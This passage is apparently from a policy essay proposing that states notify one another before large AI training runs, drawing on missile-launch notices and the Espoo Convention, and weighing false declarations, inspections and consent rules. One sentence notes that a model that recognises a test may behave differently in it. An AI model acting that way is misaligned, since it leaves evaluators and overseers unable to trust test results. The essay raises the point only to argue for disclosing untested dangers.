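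Missile-launch notices are a somewhat encouraging precedent, because two sides with strong reasons to distrust each other still found it useful to know that a launch was only a test. AI notices could serve the same purpose. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, already knowing about the system and having someone to call would make Beijing less likely to suspect an attack. Fixed reply periods would limit deliberate delay. A state in the lead would still reveal more than one trying to catch up, so it would probably want something in return, such as inspections of the other side's data centres.

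### Unknown risks, many recipients and false declarations

An assessment before training cannot predict everything a model will be able to do. Engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a reactor will contain before they build it, but AI developers have no equally reliable way to predict a model's ability to hack or deceive. Testing again before each new use only partly solves this problem, because a test can only find abilities that the testers look for, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In the second and third assessments, the company should therefore state which dangers it did not test for, as Appendix II of the Espoo Convention requires for gaps in knowledge.

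Notifying nearly 200 states would be practical for frontier AI, though not for greenhouse gases, because far fewer companies train frontier models than burn fuel. If 40 training runs a year passed the threshold and each needed three notices, every government would receive 120 notices a year, or about one every three days. A secretariat could publish the general part of each notice on a shared platform, as the clearing-house for the high seas does. The number of notices would grow as computing became cheaper, so states would have to raise the threshold from time to time or add a capability test to it.

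False declarations are a more serious problem. Satellites can detect a missile launch, which makes a missing notice obvious. They can also show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could also divide a training run among several sites. Inspectors could check chip sales records, electricity use and computer logs, but this would require much more access than the United States or China has offered.

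Without inspections, a government could probably hide a military training run. Notification could still work for commercial models, because a company that wants customers has to reveal its model eventually. If a company in state A released a model that nobody had declared, the breach would be as easy to prove as Uruguay's failure to notify Argentina. Employees or regulators in other countries might notice the model before its release. A declaration would also give inspectors a specific claim to check, if states ever accept inspections.

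### Should other states be able to refuse?

The procedure in the example leaves the decision to state A, which must balance the model's benefits against the danger to others. Suppose the training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. With a world population of eight billion, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. If state A has 4% of the world's people, about 77,000 of those expected deaths are abroad. Its government might honestly believe that new medicines from the model will save more lives than this.

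That calculation depends on a probability nobody knows. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is eight million lives. That average does not account for the fact that nobody would be left to rebuild or change the rule, and the factors in article 10 do not specify how much benefit could justify even a small chance of extinction.

The best argument for requiring consent is that states already insist on it before they receive a barrel of used solvent, so it seems odd to give them less say over something that might kill their whole population.

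A government can block online access to the model within its own territory. That protects its citizens from some uses of the model, but not from an agent that enters the country's networks from abroad or from a virus that someone designs with the model's help. To prevent those harms, the government would need a say in the model's training or release in state A.

Giving that say to each state separately would amount to a ban. Even if each of 190 governments were 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree is about 1 in 17,000. Supporters of the Californian draft treaty may want a ban, but then states should debate it and its drawbacks openly, not arrive at it through a consent rule. The companies most willing to ignore the rule would also gain an advantage over those that obeyed it.

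Collective consent is easier to defend. Runs above a high threshold, or models that failed specified safety tests, could require approval from an international body by a three-quarters majority. This would prevent a single rival from blocking a run and state A from approving its own. The body would need inspectors, and the leading AI states would have to accept being outvoted. Neither seems likely soon. VOA reports that Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

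Advance notice is a much smaller commitment for those governments. The United States and China could extend their incident channel to cover planned training runs without giving up control over any decision. They could begin by sharing the date and size of each run, and add test results once each side had found the other's notices accurate. A disaster could reach other countries just as easily, but they would gain nothing from a purely bilateral arrangement, so the two governments should send at least the general warnings to every country.
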